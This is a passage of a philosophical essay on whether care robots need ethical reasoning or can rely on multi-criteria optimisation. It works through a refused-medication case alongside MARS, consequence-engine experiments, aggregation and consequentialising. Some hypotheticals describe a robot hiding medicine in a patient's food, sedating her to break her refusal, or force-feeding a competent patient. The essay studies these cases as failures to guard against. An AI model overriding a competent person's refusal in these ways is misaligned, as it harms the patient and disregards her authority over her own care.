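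The critic can also point out that the scores 3, 2 and 1 only record a ranking that somebody had already worked out, and do not cover an evening when the woman gives a reason nobody foresaw. The proof guarantees a score for every consistent ranking, including cruel ones, so it supports optimisation less than its defenders might hope. Defenders still need to show that criteria chosen in advance will rank options well in situations the designers have not seen. A formula over measured criteria can at least be applied to a new situation, unlike a bare list of verdicts.

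### Ethics as a multi-criteria problem

Some researchers treat ethical questions as multi-criteria problems from the start. In *Toward a rational and ethical sociotechnical system of autonomous vehicles* (2021), Dubljević, List and colleagues used multi-criteria decision analysis, which breaks a complicated judgement into smaller ratings and combines them. They compared four policies for automated vehicles: keeping the present system without them, letting companies introduce them unregulated, regulating them but allowing private ownership, and allowing only regulated commercial fleets.

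Nineteen experts, from fields including philosophy, engineering and political science, rated the policies on 13 harms, such as road deaths and lost driving jobs. For the three policies that would introduce automated vehicles, they also rated eight benefits, such as preserving the environment. Each expert said how much each criterion mattered. The researchers rescaled these weights to total 100 and used them to combine the ratings in a weighted sum. Regulated fleets did the least harm and brought the greatest benefits, slightly ahead of regulated private ownership, and the present system did the most harm.

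Fleets came out ahead on both totals, so the experts did not have to decide how much harm a given benefit would excuse. The conflict that makes the medication case difficult appeared only among the individual ratings that made up the totals. The unregulated policy did at least as well as the regulated ones at promoting societal value, for example through economic activity, but its other ratings outweighed this.

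The comparison also has some built-in bias. The results show no benefits for the present system because the researchers used it as the baseline and did not ask about its benefits. The experts rated everything on a 4-point scale and saw the results before rating everything again on a 10-point scale, so the agreement between the two rounds is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent surveys would be. Most of the experts are also co-authors of the paper.

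More importantly for autonomous machines, the experts rated policies, not a vehicle's choices on the road. They met for a workshop, discussed the criteria at length and revised the list after a trial survey. A robot applying fixed weights at nine in the evening cannot do any of that. But a care home could use the same procedure to decide which refusals its robots should report, which might be a better use of the method than building it into the robots.

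Badea (2022), in *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS*, does bring this kind of analysis into the machine's own decision. MARS stands for Multi-valued Action Reasoning System. Its user lists the values at stake and gives each action an impact of 1 on every value it promotes, −1 on every value it demotes and 0 on the rest. The user also sorts the values into ranked layers called strata. A higher stratum has lexical priority over all lower ones, and within a stratum the program can add the impacts, with or without weights. It prefers action a to action b if, in the highest stratum where their totals differ,

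Σ w(v) · i(a, v) > Σ w(v) · i(b, v)

Here i(a, v) is the impact of action a on value v, w(v) is the weight of that value, and each sum runs over the values in the stratum.

Badea's example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and urgently needs more. He could take some from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic, without her permission. Taking it promotes Hal's life and demotes Carla's life and her property rights, and leaving it does the reverse. A selfish Hal puts his own life in the top stratum, so he takes the insulin. An egalitarian Hal puts both lives in the top stratum, where each action totals 0. Property rights, in the stratum below, then break the tie, so he leaves the insulin.

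The egalitarian verdict is fragile because property counts only when the two lives cancel out exactly. If Hal's life had a weight of 1.01 and Carla's a weight of 1, taking the insulin would win in the top stratum and property would not be considered. The simple scale also treats Hal's urgent need and the risk to Carla as equally serious, though Badea allows for finer degrees of impact.

In the refused medication case, notifying the nurse promotes protection and demotes respect, accepting the refusal does the opposite, and asking might count as neutral on both. If the two values are in one stratum with equal weights, all three options total 0, so MARS would return all of them as preferred. Badea also describes an evaluation rule that prefers the action that demotes the fewest values. Under that rule the robot asks, since asking demotes neither. Whoever selects the evaluation rule therefore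 decides the case before weights are considered.

Badea considers this flexibility a strength, because MARS can model many moral outlooks, and reports that it could be adjusted to recreate the results of several earlier systems. But recreating those results mainly shows that MARS can represent verdicts that people have already reached. The paper defines correctness as making the decision that the users want. That is a reasonable test for a modelling tool, but a care robot also needs to do well in cases where nobody has yet decided what they want.

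A robot using MARS on the evening of the refusal would represent respect for the woman as a value while still optimising. Badea presents MARS as a step towards explicit ethical agents, and says designers could also use its results to write fixed rules for implicit ones.

### A robot that scores simulated outcomes

With MARS, someone has to specify how each action affects each value. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, built a robot that instead predicts the effects of its actions using a "consequence engine", a simulation of the robot and its surroundings, including anyone moving nearby. Before the robot acts, the engine simulates each possible next move and estimates how much danger it would create.

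They explain the idea with a person walking towards a hole in the ground. A danger score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole. If the robot stands still or turns left, it scores 0 and the person scores 10. If it goes straight ahead, both fall in. If it turns right, it bumps into the person before she reaches the hole, and both score 4. The robot follows a simple rule. If the person is equally safe whatever it does, it picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action least dangerous for the person. Here it turns right and causes a minor collision to prevent a serious fall.

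The trials used small wheeled robots and a virtual hole. One robot had the consequence engine, while another stood in for the person and could not detect the hole. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves up to ten seconds ahead. It scored them with a weighted sum instead of the simple rule, and the robot made the move with the highest score. As Dennis and colleagues describe it, each score depended on how close the move brought the robot to its goal and to the "humans", and whether it put the robot or a "human" in danger.

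On its own, the robot always avoided the hole. When another robot, standing in for a human, headed for the hole, it left its route every time to divert that robot, then went on to its goal. Winfield and colleagues then added a second "human", which started at the same distance from the hole as the first and also headed towards it. In 33 runs, the robot rescued at least one of them about 58 per cent of the time (19 runs), including both 9 per cent of the time (3 runs), and rescued nobody in the other 14. In one of these failures it tried to save both, hesitated between them until it was too late, and then turned round and carried on to its goal.

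Even the successes were partly luck. The robots never started in exactly the same positions or at the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one "human" before the other and sent the robot towards that one. Without this noise, nothing in the engine would have favoured either one.

Any method that gives the two "humans" equal value, including careful ethical reasoning, will rate the two rescues as equally good when everything else is equal, so the tie doesn't show that optimisation in particular fails in a real dilemma. A person in the robot's place would presumably pick one and run. The robot had no way to break a tie, and because the engine started afresh every half second, there was probably little to keep the robot committed to a rescue it had begun.

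Winfield and colleagues deliberately did not add a rule for choosing between the two, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. This is a fair objection to rules that favour, say, children over adults or owners over strangers. It is a less convincing reason to have no rule at all, since a coin toss favours nobody and would probably have saved someone in most of the 14 failed runs.

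Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine with lexical priority in place of the weighted sum. Their program adds up the severity of the outcomes for humans and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. Among those, it keeps the actions that are least bad for the robot. A separate step then chooses the remaining action that brings the robot closest to its goal. If two rescues were equally good for the humans and equally safe for the robot, the robot would save whichever person was closer to where it was already going. It would not hesitate, but it would be choosing whom to rescue by the sort of engineering tie-break that Winfield and colleagues wanted to avoid.

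The rebuilt engine is easier to check. Dennis and colleagues used a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of another program, to prove that the engine selects an action that leads to a human falling in the hole only if every other action would too. But the engine evaluated only one move ahead, so ranking each move correctly did not guarantee a good result. On their simulated grid, one "human" never fell in, while the other fell in with a probability of about 0.72. The robot always moved first to a far corner, the safe square closest to its goal, which left the hole between it and the second "human".

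In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) describe a later engine, run on humanoid robots, that combines constraints and sums. If an action keeps the human's predicted safety above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, the engine considers the robot's safety and whether the robot is obeying orders. Otherwise it considers only the human's safety. They acknowledge that an engine's ethical rules depend on how it reduces several predicted outcomes to a single value.

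The later engine also imposes its best option only when that option beats the next best by at least 0.2, which stops the robot from switching between actions because of trivial differences. This might help a robot stick to a rescue it has begun, but it would not help the robot start one when two rescues are equally good, because neither would beat the other by 0.2. The four published experiments did not test this situation, since each involved only one "human".

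In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), on the website Robohub, Winfield asks whether the original machine deserves to be called ethical. Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, a philosopher who read the paper, told him that the robot could attend to one kind of moral consideration, consequences, which nearly every plausible moral theory takes into account. Winfield calls the robot an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, because it predicts the effects of its actions and applies ethical rules to them. He also calls it an "ethical zombie", because its rules for minimising harm are hard-coded and it cannot justify its decisions afterwards. If he is right, a robot that uses a weighted sum can be an explicit ethical agent, so calling a robot one does not settle whether it needs more than optimisation.

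The refused medication would be much harder for a consequence engine to handle than the hole. With a good medical model, the engine might predict the effect of a missed dose. But Dennis and Fisher point out that simulation is not an effective way to establish risks to people's free will and autonomy. The robot cannot tell from the woman's position in her flat whether a call to the nurse would feel to her like help or a betrayal. The simplest way to find out would be to ask her.

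### Who sets the criteria and the weights

Somebody has to choose the criteria for each of these systems and set the weights, minimums or strata. The Andersons' system GenEth learns its principle from ethicists' verdicts on cases, but somebody still has to choose the ethicists. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes two tasks involved in these choices. Moral aggregation combines the considerations that bear on an option, such as the woman's health, her refusal and her privacy. Social aggregation combines different people's views about what the machine should do. Dubljević and colleagues did both, since each expert's weights combined the harms and benefits, and the researchers then pooled the experts' ratings.

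Baum and Slavkovik show how much depends on moral aggregation, the rule for combining moral factors. In their example, a program has to decide whether to remove a famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack, based on the child's nakedness, the picture's public-domain status and its historical importance. Removing the picture is favourable on the first factor, neutral on the second and unfavourable on the third. Keeping it is unfavourable on the first and favourable on the other two. If an option must be favourable on at least two factors to be permissible, the program must keep the picture. If being unfavourable on any factor rules an option out, neither option is permissible.

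They divide a machine's moral decision into three stages. The machine evaluates the options, determines which are permissible, and selects one of those. In the medication example, the requirement that respect be at least 3 belongs to the second stage and maximising protection to the third. This division is useful because it lets people argue about the minimum separately from everything else. The woman might insist on a minimum of 3 but not mind how the robot chooses among the options that meet it.

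Even modest mathematical conditions can favour one answer. One of the minimal requirements Baum and Slavkovik list for combining moral values is that adding another positive value must raise the total. A sum with positive weights meets this requirement, but minimising the largest shortfall does not. If the robot added privacy as a third criterion and gave the option of asking and returning a 6 for it, the largest shortfall would still be 6 and the option would gain nothing. A designer who accepts this reasonable-sounding requirement therefore rules out one of the methods that would have led the robot to ask.

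Baum and Slavkovik argue that settling disagreements about weights by consulting everyone affected and combining their answers only moves the moral question elsewhere, because someone still has to decide who counts, how to find out what they think and how to combine their views. Suppose the woman and her doctor would both give protection a weight of 0.4, and her daughter would give it 0.9. If they voted, accepting the refusal would beat notifying the nurse by two to one. But the average weight is about 0.57, so a weighted sum using that average favours notifying the nurse. Averaging lets the daughter's view prevail over the other two because it counts how strongly she holds it, which voting ignores.

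One could also object that the three should not have an equal say about the woman's own medicine. Baum and Slavkovik discuss the economist Amartya Sen's liberalism condition, which lets particular individuals decide some matters, whatever everyone else prefers. Sen proved that no procedure can always satisfy both this condition and certain other attractive conditions, but Baum and Slavkovik still find it persuasive for personal devices, including household robots. Such a device may be designed to reflect its user's moral outlook, and imposing an average of many people's views would violate the user's autonomy.

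For the refused medication, this suggests that the woman should set the minimum for respect herself, with her doctor's advice. But if the nurse also looks after other patients, they too should have a say in how readily the robot may call the nurse away from them.

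## Testing whether something ethical is missing from the score

Even if the right people set the weights and minimums, an optimiser may leave out something that matters ethically. Critics have suggested that it might miss a patient's right to refuse, for example, or the intention behind an act. Defenders of optimisation can usually answer by switching to another kind of optimiser, so each objection needs testing against optimisers that use constraints or priorities as well as those that use a weighted sum.

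### One patient now or others later

The hospital robot that Baum, Hermanns and Speith imagined has to choose between resuscitating a patient and keeping enough charge to reach its charging station. Suppose its designers value a saved life at V = 1,000 points and a flat battery at −100. Let s be the chance that the resuscitation works, and L the number of later patients the robot can expect to save if it recharges now. The two options then score

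staying: s · V − 100

leaving: L · V

In Baum and colleagues' version, later emergencies are almost certain. If there will be two later emergency patients and the robot has a 0.6 probability of saving each, L is 1.2. If it also has a 0.6 probability of saving the patient in the room, staying scores 500 and leaving scores 1,200. Raising V to 10,000 changes the scores to 5,900 for staying and 12,000 for leaving, so the robot still leaves.

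A low chance of success can also make the robot leave, even if its forecast includes no later emergencies. Leaving then scores 0, so the robot stays only if s is above 0.1. At s = 0.05, staying scores −50, and the robot abandons a dying patient to protect its battery. The designers can correct this by raising V to 10,000, which raises the score for staying to 400. But for any finite V, the robot will leave if the chance of success is below 100/V.

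A defender of optimisation can reply by giving lives lexical priority, so that they always come before battery charge. The robot then stays with the patient however small the chance of success, provided it expects no later emergencies. This doesn't help in Baum and colleagues' version, because the later patients' lives have the same priority as the life in the room. The designers would have to give top priority specifically to helping the patient the robot is with.

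That absolute priority can greatly reduce the number of expected rescues. If s is 0.001, the robot gives up 1.2 expected rescues for one chance in a thousand. After a disaster, to treat others, doctors may pass over a casualty who has almost no chance of survival, and few people think this is wrong.

The drawback is even greater when the robot is not yet in the room and can't tell why someone is calling. If the slightest chance of an emergency takes absolute priority, the robot has to answer every call, even one for a glass of water, and will never recharge while someone is calling.

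Baum and colleagues encounter this problem in their own proposal. They first describe a "deontic filter", which removes forbidden options before the planner chooses. The robot must answer an urgent request, and must recharge if the request is minor and answering it would leave the robot stranded. But the filter only works if the urgency of the request is known. When it is uncertain, they multiply each principle's importance by the probability that it applies. If the duty to answer urgent calls has an importance of 100 and the duty to recharge has 5, then at a 2 per cent chance of an emergency, answering scores 2 and recharging 4.9. At 10 per cent, answering scores 10 and recharging 4.5.

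The robot then adds these points to each option's expected utility and picks the option with the highest total. Baum and colleagues describe this step as multi-objective optimisation. They accept that nobody could verify that such a robot would attempt a rescue whenever there was any hope of success. For systems such as autonomous weapons, they would let the filter override everything else, even if that sometimes left the machine with no permitted option.

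The battery case is therefore a good objection to combining everything in one expected score, but a suitable constraint or priority can make the robot stay. The designers still have to decide how small a chance is too small to count, as they would for an explicitly ethical robot.

### A refusal that removes a reason

When the robot scored the refused medication, it weighed the woman's health against her refusal. Some philosophers would say that a competent refusal instead excludes certain reasons from the decision. Joseph Raz called a reason exclusionary if it is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. For example, a rule may require a judge to disregard unlawfully obtained evidence, even if the judge finds it entirely convincing. Similarly, the woman's refusal may mean that the benefit to her own health, however large, is no longer a reason to medicate her against her will. Other reasons,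 such as a danger to someone else, would still count.

The difference appears when the stakes change. Suppose a new version of the drug works twice as well, so that missing a dose does her twice as much harm. A robot that weighs her refusal against her health moves closer to overriding it, and will override it if the benefit is large enough. If the refusal is exclusionary, the robot has a stronger reason to make sure that she understands the risk, but still no reason to hide the tablet in her food. Baum and colleagues suggest that contexts other than health care may need reasons that "silence" others, but refused treatment suggests that health care needs them too.

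An optimiser can respect a patient's competent refusal of medication if its designers add a constraint that forbids hiding the medication or forcing her to take it. The robot then chooses the highest-scoring option that remains. The score should still include her health, because it is a good reason to ask whether she knows the danger.

Robert Nozick's idea of side constraints creates a related difficulty. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) explains it with a case in which killing one innocent person would stop someone else from killing two. One should kill if the aim is to minimise violations of rights, but not if rights are side constraints on what each person may do. Suppose that without her tablets the woman will probably go into hospital, where hurried staff will override two of her refusals. A robot that minimised overridden refusals would hide a tablet in her supper tonight to prevent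 both. But her right to refuse is surely a reason against doing that.

The optimiser needs a constraint on what the robot does now, not a running total of violations. A constraint such as "Never hide medicine from a competent patient" is easy to write. The argument from rights therefore rules out a score that treats refusal as one more quantity, but not constrained optimisation. Establishing that the patient is competent is harder. If the robot estimates a 90 per cent chance that she understands her situation, someone must have decided whether that is enough for the constraint to apply.

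### The same outcome with a different intention

According to the doctrine of double effect, two acts can have the same effects and yet one can be permissible and the other wrong. Two of the authors of Nallur and colleagues' paper, Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, trace the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas and ultimately to Augustine. In its usual form, it permits an act with a good effect and a bad one if four conditions hold:

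1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The agent intends the good effect and only foresees the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu imagine a freight yard staffed by robots, one of which diverts a runaway train so that it destroys one robot instead of five. The diversion would have saved the five even if the other track had been empty, so the loss of the one robot is a side effect. If the robot had instead pushed another into the train's path to stop it, one robot would still be lost and five saved, but the collision would be the means of saving them, which the doctrine of double effect forbids.

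A care robot could face the same distinction. Suppose the woman is in pain, and a painkiller would relieve it but also make her drowsy and less likely to keep refusing her heart tablet. A robot might give her the painkiller to relieve the pain, or give the same dose to weaken her resistance. The effects on her are the same in either case, so a score based only on what happens to her would also be the same.

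A defender of optimisation can reply by examining how the robot chose the plan. Suppose a small dose scores 6 for pain relief. A larger dose scores 7 for relief, loses 3 for drowsiness and gains 4 because she will stop refusing the heart tablet, for a total of 8. Without those 4 points, the larger dose would score only 4 and the robot would have chosen the small one. The robot therefore chose the larger dose because of its effect on her refusal, and a constraint could forbid any plan that scores highest only because of such an effect.

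The test is imperfect. If the larger dose scored 10 for relief, it would win with or without the 4 points, so the robot would pass even though its score still rewarded it for wearing down her refusal. In Nallur and colleagues' paper, Louise Dennis writes that it is far from clear that any formal account of what it means for a machine to intend an outcome, or merely foresee it, is philosophically satisfactory. Explicit ethical programs that use the doctrine need such an account as much as optimisers do.

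Philosophers also disagree about whether intention affects what is permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon have argued that a bad intention generally reflects on the person and doesn't make the act impermissible. If they are right, the outcome score includes everything the robot needs to choose, though a buyer would still want to know whether the software rewards sedation. The score does omit something if the doctrine is right, but constraints on plans can represent it about as well as current ethical programs can. Followers of the doctrine would still need a way to weigh good against bad, because its fourth condition requires it.

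### What else the robot could have done

The robot could call a nurse without asking the woman if she were unconscious, but making the same call while she is awake and able to answer would be going behind her back. This difference alone is no problem for a fixed score, which can rank asking her first, calling without asking second and doing nothing third. The robot would then ask her whenever she can answer and otherwise call the nurse.

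A problem arises when the presence of one option changes how two others compare. Suppose the woman is awake on two evenings, with the same risk both times, but on the first the robot cannot ask her anything because its speaker and screen are broken. Her doctor thinks that on the first evening the robot may either call the nurse or leave her alone. On the second, it may ask her or leave her alone, but must not call the nurse without asking.

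No fixed score produces these verdicts if the robot may choose any option with the highest score. Calling and leaving her alone must score the same for both to be permissible on the first evening, but leaving her alone must score higher to be the only permissible option on the second.

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Amartya Sen argues that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses, as well as on the result. The woman misses the same dose whether she skips it or the robot withholds it, but she has made a decision about her own body only if she skips it. Sen thinks that maximising can accommodate such concerns if it is formulated appropriately, although this would require significantly modifying the regularities that standard models of rational choice assume.

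Designers could add a criterion that penalises the robot for calling the nurse when it could have asked first. This is easy to compute because the robot knows its options. But if designers may add any fact about the available options, every pattern of behaviour maximises some score, so we cannot predict what the robot will do just from knowing that it maximises one. Designers need an ethical reason for including one fact and not another. Here they have one, since going behind her back is disrespectful only when the robot had an alternative. The objection is therefore sound against fixed scores for actions, but an optimiser can avoid it by taking the alternatives into account.

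### When no ranking exists

All these replies assume that somebody can rank the options once the right considerations are included. The philosopher Ruth Chang denies that this is always possible. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes her objection to the "trichotomy assumption" that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. She thinks two options can also be "on a par", meaning that each is better in some respects and neither is better overall, but they are not equal.

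Improving one option slightly shows the difference. Suppose someone cannot say whether it is better to call the nurse or accept the woman's refusal. If the two options were exactly equal, any small improvement to the call, such as sending a nurse she likes, would settle the matter. But someone who was torn before would probably still be torn. In a weighted sum with equal weights, however, both options score 5, so raising the call to 5.1 decides the case.

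In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that agents relying on multi-objective optimisation are structurally unable to identify incommensurable options. This may be true whether or not the robot uses weights. Without weights, it can only discard dominated options, so almost every choice looks undecided. An option that scores 10 for protection and 0 for respect remains alongside one that scores 9.9 and 9, though hardly anyone would hesitate between them. With fixed weights, the robot never finds two options incomparable, because either one total is higher or the two are equal.

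A defender of optimisation can give the robot a range of weights, say from 0.4 to 0.6 for protection, and count one option as better only if it scores higher across the whole range. The option scoring 9.9 and 9 then beats the one scoring 10 and 0. Calling the nurse wins at 0.6 and loses at 0.4, so the robot reports no ranking between calling and accepting. It still reports none if the nurse is one the woman likes. This suggests that only optimisers with a single set of weights have this limitation, though somebody still has to choose the range's limits.

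In an interview with Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), Chang says that AI should present hard choices to people, who can resolve them by commitment. The woman, for example, might decide that she would rather live with some risk than have nurses called to her home, and make that her policy. This would give the robot a definite instruction, which her earlier preferences did not provide.

But she may be asleep when the choice arises. Sen points out that people may have to choose even if they haven't finished judging. The robot can then take any option that no other option beats, even if it is not at least as good as all the others. Brown compares this to promising a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain. A trip to Salisbury Cathedral keeps the promise if no sight is more impressive, even if we can't say it is at least as impressive as Stonehenge.

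The robot should also keep track of its choices. Suppose it plans a nurse's visit at six, cancels it, and later schedules one at nine. If having no visit is on a par with a visit at either time, neither change seems wrong. But a visit at nine may be clearly worse than one at six, in which case the robot has ended up with a worse plan than it started with.

If Chang is right, a single score misrepresents some choices. An ethical program that always reached a verdict would misrepresent them too, so Chang's view is a better argument for letting the woman decide than for giving the machine ethical reasoning.

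### Explaining and checking the choice

Dennis and Fisher object on practical grounds that optimising over several ethical features works against scrutability and verification. They say little about why it would, and more about why those two properties matter. People may put up with a satnav that picks strange routes without explanation, but they are less likely to accept a system that violates their privacy and cannot explain why. Dennis and Fisher also think that systems which can seriously damage a community's moral values need to be verified as rigorously as safety-critical systems.

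One proposed alternative is an "ethical arbiter", a program of explicit rules that chooses between options using evidence from separate modules, such as one for privacy and one for safety. Engineers can check the rules separately from the evidence. If a robot wrongly calls a nurse, they can find out whether it misjudged the danger or followed a bad rule.

But a small optimiser can be equally open to inspection. A robot that uses a weighted sum of two criteria could report both scores and the weight at which its choice would change. The rebuilt consequence engine that Dennis and colleagues verified was an optimiser. An explicit principle can also be complicated. Dennis and Fisher note that a fairly simple case study by the Andersons needed a principle with 13 regions, each covering a different combination of ethical features. How hard a program is to inspect depends more on its size and where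 its scores come from than on whether it optimises.

Explaining a choice is still different from justifying it. If the woman asks why the robot called the nurse, "protection has a weight of 0.6" may be a correct explanation, but it gives her no reason she can dispute. If the robot says it called because it thought she had forgotten yesterday's dose, she can reply that she took it in the kitchen. Designers could store such reasons alongside the weights, but Baum and colleagues warn that explanations constructed after a decision may not reflect how the system made it.

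In Baum and colleagues' framework, the arguments that produce a decision also explain it, and a person with the same information could work out the result independently. They conclude that such a system may not be verifiably ethical, but that its behaviour is always justifiable. By contrast, engineers might be able to prove that the robot obeys a hard constraint against hiding medicine without the robot being able to explain why the constraint matters.

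Dennis and Fisher's objection is therefore persuasive against large or opaque scoring systems, particularly learned ones whose criteria nobody can read, but much weaker against a short list of criteria with a few constraints. In the medication case, a designer could probably write either a readable score or readable rules, and with either, the woman would need a reason she could dispute.

### Building the missing consideration into the outcome

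In these exchanges, critics name something the score leaves out and defenders add it. Philosophers call the general strategy consequentialising, which means restating a non-consequentialist view as a ranking of outcomes to maximise. James Dreier's method, which Brown quotes, is to take whatever features of an action are relevant under the theory and build them into the consequences. If breaking promises is wrong, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence.

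Absolute prohibitions need a stronger penalty. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives the example of a ban on lying, which roughly tells each agent to assign infinite disvalue to its own lies. If an agent is unsure whether its answers are lies, and one has a 1 per cent chance of being a lie while another has a 90 per cent chance, both have an expected value of minus infinity, so they score the same. Giving the ban lexical priority would avoid the tie, but then the smallest difference in the chance of lying would override every other consideration.

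The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a procedure that ranks the outcome of every permitted act above the outcomes of the forbidden alternatives. Someone can follow it without understanding why a moral theory forbids anything. The procedure only records verdicts that somebody has already reached, just as assigning the scores 3, 2 and 1 to a finished ranking only records its order.

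Philosophers consequentialise for different reasons. Some want an outcome-based theory that avoids utilitarianism's harsher conclusions. Others think the original theory and its restatement are the same view in different notation, as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. Seth Lazar consequentialises so that he can apply decision theory to a non-consequentialist view when information is incomplete, and a robot's designer needs to do much the same.

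Conversely, one could "Kantianise" utilitarianism by saying that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximises happiness. So being able to restate an ethical theory as optimisation doesn't show that it was about optimisation all along.

Brown proves that some theories resist the strategy. Let Rᵢ(A) be the set of options that a theory permits agent i to choose from a finite set A. Each option is a complete way the world might turn out. Brown shows that a theory amounts to maximising exactly one complete ranking of outcomes if and only if it meets three conditions:

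- Agent neutrality: Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A), so the same options are right whoever is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: Rᵢ(A) is never empty, so there is always a right option.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is also wrong in every other choice where x is available.

The proof constructs the ranking from choices between two options. One outcome counts as at least as good as another if the theory permits choosing it when those are the only two options. The theory has no dilemmas, so it permits at least one option in any pair, which makes the ranking complete. Dominance and the absence of dilemmas together make the ranking transitive and ensure that it gives the right verdicts when there are more than two options. Agent neutrality means the same ranking applies to everyone.

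Nozick's side constraints fail the first condition. If you violate a right in one possible world and I violate one in another, the constraints require each of us to choose the world in which the other does it. A theory that absolutely forbids violating rights fails the second condition if a person can face a situation where every option violates one.

"Satisficing", or accepting anything good enough, fails the third. In Brown's example, an option is right if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as every alternative. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120, the 80 option is wrong because it falls short of 96, which is 80 per cent of 120. If an option that produces 60 replaces the 120 option, the threshold falls to 80 and the 80 option becomes right, even though the 100 option is still available.

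These limits matter less for a care robot than for a moral theory. A designer needs a ranking for one robot, so it doesn't matter that someone else ought to rank the outcomes differently. Recognising a moral dilemma doesn't help the robot choose either, because it has to do something even if every option is wrong. Somebody may still owe the woman an apology afterwards. Dominance is more relevant, because the doctor's verdicts about the broken speaker violate it. But engineers can easily write a program that satisfices or takes the available options into account, so multi-criteria optimisation covers more than consequentialism in Brown's sense.

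Paul Hurley's *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) goes further than Brown, claiming that even standard alternatives to consequentialism, such as Aristotelian virtue ethics and Kantian ethics, cannot be consequentialised. Others accept that the translation gives the right verdicts but think it gets the explanation backwards. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, W. D. Ross and E. F. Carritt held that breaking a promise is bad only because it is wrong. The consequentialiser says instead that it is wrong because the outcome ranks lower.

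Designers can only compare programs on the cases they have thought of, and programs that agree on those may differ on others. If two programs agreed in every possible situation, the woman would have little reason to care which one her robot ran, apart from the explanations it gave her. Suppose one robot loses points whenever it acts against the word "no", while another respects her refusals because they express decisions that she understands. They behave identically on ordinary evenings. Then she has a high fever and says "no" to her tablets, to water and to a question about her name. The first robot still leaves her alone, while the second has reason to doubt that she is refusing anything.

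The remaining dispute is mostly about where the ranking comes from. This matters little to what the robot does in a closed setting where every case is listed, but in her home it determines what the robot does in situations that nobody ranked in advance.

### A consideration that nobody made a criterion

Consequentialising can add a consideration to the score only if somebody has noticed it. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* describes what Chang calls the covering problem, which is how to get AI to cover all and only the purposes for which people design it. A consideration left out of a weighted sum has a weight of zero, so the robot will sacrifice any amount of it for the slightest gain in something the sum includes.

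Suppose the designers forgot to include privacy as a criterion. When the woman misses a dose, the robot can telephone the nurse, which scores 9.9 for protection, or post a message in a group chat that includes the nurse and the woman's relatives, which scores 10 because someone might see it sooner. If the two options score the same for respect, the robot tells her relatives about the missed dose for a gain of 0.1. Switching to lexical priority or to the smallest shortfall doesn't help, because those methods also compare only the criteria they are given.

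A cautious designer could make the robot check with a person before it does anything unusual, or prefer the more familiar of two options whose scores are close. Either precaution might have kept the message out of the group chat. But neither would give the robot a way to identify what was wrong with the message, so it might telephone a neighbour instead next time.

Explicit ethical reasoning has the same weakness if it works from a fixed list of duties. A robot programmed only with duties to prevent harm, do good and respect refusals has no reason to avoid the group chat unless one of them covers privacy. To do better, it would have to recognise a new consideration when one came up. If the woman said that her son-in-law had no business knowing about her heart, a human carer would understand the mistake and be more careful about her other secrets too. A robot with fixed criteria or duties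 could record the complaint, but it would make the same mistake again until somebody changed the list.

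## Considering how to do without ethical reasoning in the machine

A robot that repeats the same mistake until somebody edits its list handles unforeseen reasons poorly, but designers don't have to leave those reasons to the robot. They can accept that the refused medication is an ethical matter and still look for a way to handle it without ethical reasoning in the robot. They can concentrate on making the robot safe, confine it to a setting where hard cases rarely come up, pass those cases to a person, or settle them before the robot is delivered.

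### Making the machine safe

Many household machines can injure people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that engineers have always dealt with this by adding safety features or limiting where people use the machine. A lawnmower has a guard over its blades, a lift door has a sensor, and people keep chainsaws away from young children. No one suggested moral reasoning as a remedy for these dangers, and Van Wynsberghe and Robbins see no reason to start with robots. They also think the word "moral" misleads buyers by inviting them to believe that the robot cares about them.

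They therefore propose a moratorium on selling robots said to reason ethically. Academics could continue to study the subject, while the public would be protected from the products. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Alan Winfield calls their demand premature because commercial development had not begun in 2019. But if such machines ever became practical, he would want public consultation first, and then tougher regulation than ordinary robots face.

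The proposal covers robots *claiming* to have ethical reasoning skills, so a manufacturer could comply by dropping the claim from its marketing and selling the same software. This would stop the deception that van Wynsberghe and Robbins object to, but would not change what the robot does after a refusal. To enforce a ban on the function itself, inspectors would have to tell ethical software from ordinary software, which they could not do by watching the robot.

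A bigger difficulty is that safety engineering works best when the machine has a safe state to fall back on. A lift can stop with its doors open, but a care robot has no equivalent when a patient refuses her medication. It may let her come to harm if it does nothing, or override her decision if it intervenes. Formosa and Ryan argue that a robot designed only for safety might try to ensure that patients always take their medication. They call the choice between safe machines and moral ones a false dichotomy.

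Fabio Fossa describes a starker case in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*. A patient who is very weak but of sound judgement decides to stop eating and let herself die. Her robot continues to feed her, skilfully and without hurting her. By engineering standards, nothing has gone wrong. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept this, since they agree that ethics cannot be reduced to safety. They would presumably say that a person should decide whether the feeding continues, but then the patient's protection depends on that person rather than on the robot's safety.

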